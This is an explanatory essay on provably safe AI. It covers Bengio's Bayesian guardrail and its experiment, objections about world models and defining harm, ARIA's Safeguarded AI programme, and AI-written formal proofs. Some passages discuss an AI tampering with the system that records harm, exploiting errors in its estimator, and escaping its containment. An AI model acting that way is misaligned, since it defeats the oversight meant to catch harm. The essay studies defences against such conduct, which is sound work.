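If ε is 1 in a billion per minute, the tank's risk of exceeding its limit within a year is at most about 1 in 1,900. To guarantee a yearly risk below 1 in 100,000, the engineers would need ε below about 1 in 53 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 years without a failure, as long as testing the whole system without a proof.

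The proof is still valuable because it turns a question about the neural network into questions about pumps, thermometers and chemistry. Engineers have long records of how pumps fail and can install a spare, but they have no such record for a newly trained network.

### Bengio's guardrail

The tank's world model came from known chemistry, but an AI that acts in more open settings has no single model that everyone trusts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that uses many competing theories of the world. It works in four steps:

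1. Give each theory a prior probability, before seeing any data.
2. Update these probabilities as observations arrive.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the proposed action, and block the action if this is above a chosen limit.

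The guarantee is an inequality:

**true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept**

This holds at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that:

**α < δ × prior probability of the true theory**

The true theory produced the data, so the data are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is small enough, the guardrail will therefore almost certainly keep the true theory, and the highest estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

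Suppose three theories remain. Theory A has a probability of 70% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm. Theory B has a probability of 25% and implies a 1% chance, and theory C has a probability of 5% and implies a 30% chance. The weighted average is about 1.8%, so a guardrail that uses it allows the action if the limit is 2%. With α at 10%, Bengio's guardrail drops theory C and also allows the action. With α at 1%, it keeps theory C and blocks the action.

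The guarantee can require a very small α. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.5% if the true theory had a prior probability of 10%, and below 1 in 20 million if its prior probability was 1 in a million. With an α that small, the guardrail would have to account for extremely improbable theories, and for almost any action, one of them might predict a disaster.

The guardrail depends on several demanding assumptions. The true theory must be on the list, and the developer must know roughly how low its prior probability could be. Each theory must give a probability for harm, and the developer must be able to calculate the updated probabilities. But the inequality does not require independent observations, which matters because an AI's actions affect what it observes next.

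The limit also applies to each action separately. An AI that takes 100,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of harm, will cause harm once every ten days on average. To meet a yearly ceiling, a developer would have to divide the allowed risk among all the actions the AI takes in a year.

### What the experiment found

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined how much each lever tended to pay. If a payment was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended, so seeking large rewards also raised the risk of an explosion. Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

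When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average estimate, and was sometimes worse on both deaths and reward. Even a guardrail that knew the hidden rule allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per pull, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on every pull has about a 93% chance of dying within 25 pulls.

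The researchers also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At larger values of α, this happened more often than the theory required. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. Less dangerous actions accounted for the good overall record, so a developer who looked only at the average could miss the failures that do the most damage.

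All 1,024 rules started with the same probability, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 1 in 20,000. That is at the cautious end, where the guardrail stops the agent from doing much. A longer game might produce enough evidence to eliminate more wrong rules and make the guardrail useful. But a frontier AI would face far more than 1,024 possible theories, and some of its mistakes could be irreversible.

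Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for realistic theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the AI might learn to exploit the network's errors. The AI might also tamper with the system that records harm. While that system works, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well. They suggest keeping both theories and counting tampering as harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt.

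### The physical world

The most common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can describe the physical world well enough. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a proof to use, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

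*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, applies the objection to machines that make DNA. To prove that a new sequence cannot hurt anyone, biologists would need to know how it interacts with the human body. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists do not know what much of human DNA does.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that current physical theories are accurate under the conditions where AI systems operate, but concede that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

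They also argue that an AI that could carry out a complicated plan against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

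The objection is strong against broad claims but much weaker against narrow ones. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a sequence on a list of known pathogens, because the machine only has to compare sequences. But they could not prove that it will never make anything dangerous, because the list leaves out pathogens that nobody has discovered or designed yet. The public often cares about broader claims than engineers can prove.

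### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, developers would still need to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug that leaves a patient at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another drug would have led to 0.7. The AI has caused harm if the default is 0.6, but not if most people with the disease do badly and the default is therefore 0.4. The definition is precise, but someone has to choose the default and how to score outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a starting point and admit that applying it to a complex world would be a challenge.

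If developers use a simpler measure in place of harm, such as the number of complaints, a capable AI may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm, for example by making it difficult to complain. It is sometimes better to define safety for the whole system. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise one correctly.

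### Large neural networks

Researchers can verify some neural networks, but frontier models are too large and too hard to interpret for a proof about their general behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, so they would replace such models with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would be uncompetitive because it means giving up generally capable AI. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

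Dalrymple and colleagues check the network's outputs, which avoids the need to verify the network itself. A verifier can approve or reject each proposed action without knowing how the AI chose it, much as the override protects the tank whatever the network decides. This works well when the system has a few well-defined actions, but it is much harder for a chatbot, because the effect of an answer depends on who reads it and what they do next.

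Developers could also try to prove that an AI cannot escape from the software that contains it. For example, they might prove that a model can reach the outside world only through one monitored channel. The proof would hold whatever the model's goals were and would remove one important doubt from a safety case. But it might not help if an employee connected the system to the internet by mistake. It also would not show whether the answers people receive through the channel are safe.

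### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its proposals.

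ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, and that he would probably have rejected every application for the money.

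The agency also cancelled the next phase of its work on physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than giving people access to a general chatbot. That aim depended on companies not making high-risk AI openly available, a possibility the agency now considers disproved. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

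This is a large change for anyone who hoped the programme would produce a standard for releasing frontier models. ARIA now mainly aims to protect systems that a dangerous AI, or a person using one, might attack. It is building open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It also funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses.

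There is good evidence that this kind of work can succeed. In an earlier American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. ARIA's results are at an earlier stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process, and is now testing its tools with companies. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

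### Proofs written by AI

The Singapore Consensus, written by an international group of researchers in 2025, judged that the methods of the time could not provide strong assurances about frontier systems. One obstacle to formal verification was the expert labour it required, often years for a single piece of software, but AI removed much of that obstacle in 2026.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with Theorem, a formal verification company. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

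In November, Google DeepMind researchers applied similar methods to Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the software that implements Signal's encryption. The proofs cover the machine code that runs, and they establish properties such as forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if someone later steals the keys. A small program at the core of Lean, a language for writing proofs, checked every step.

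Other groups are verifying the software and hardware that AI runs on. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes a company that is formalising a programming language for Nvidia's chips to prove that programs for them are correct. Such a proof could show that a chip multiplies numbers correctly while running a model, but not that the model's answers are safe.

The Singapore Consensus's judgement still holds for the behaviour of frontier models, since none of these proofs covers what a large model will do. But strong assurances about much of the software around a model have become practical. A developer could now aim to verify the programs that protect its model's weights or restrict what the model can access. ARIA warns that attackers can still use routes that the proofs do not cover, so developers will need other defences too.

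### Can AI write the specification?

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the required properties and how the processor works. Reviewers have far less to read, but an error in those 26,000 lines could mean that the proofs establish the wrong property.

Chaudhuri and colleagues let their AI agents search for proofs on their own, but a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Signal is also a favourable case, because cryptographers have spent decades working out what secure messaging means. Nobody has similarly worked out what it means for a general-purpose AI to avoid causing a catastrophe.

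AI can still help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose new ones, criticise existing ones and find cases where two versions give different results. For the chemical tank, one engineer might require the temperature to stay below 100 degrees at every moment, while another might require only the average over each minute to stay below 100. An AI could describe a ten-second spike that only the second rule allows and ask the engineers which rule they meant. They would still need to know whether such a spike is dangerous.

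Using AI to write specifications also requires more trust than using it to write proofs. A proof checker rejects a false proof, whatever the abilities or motives of the AI that wrote it, but it will accept a valid proof that a system meets a specification even if the specification leaves out an important danger. People can look for omissions themselves or ask another AI to look, but they have no equally reliable way to know that they have found them all.
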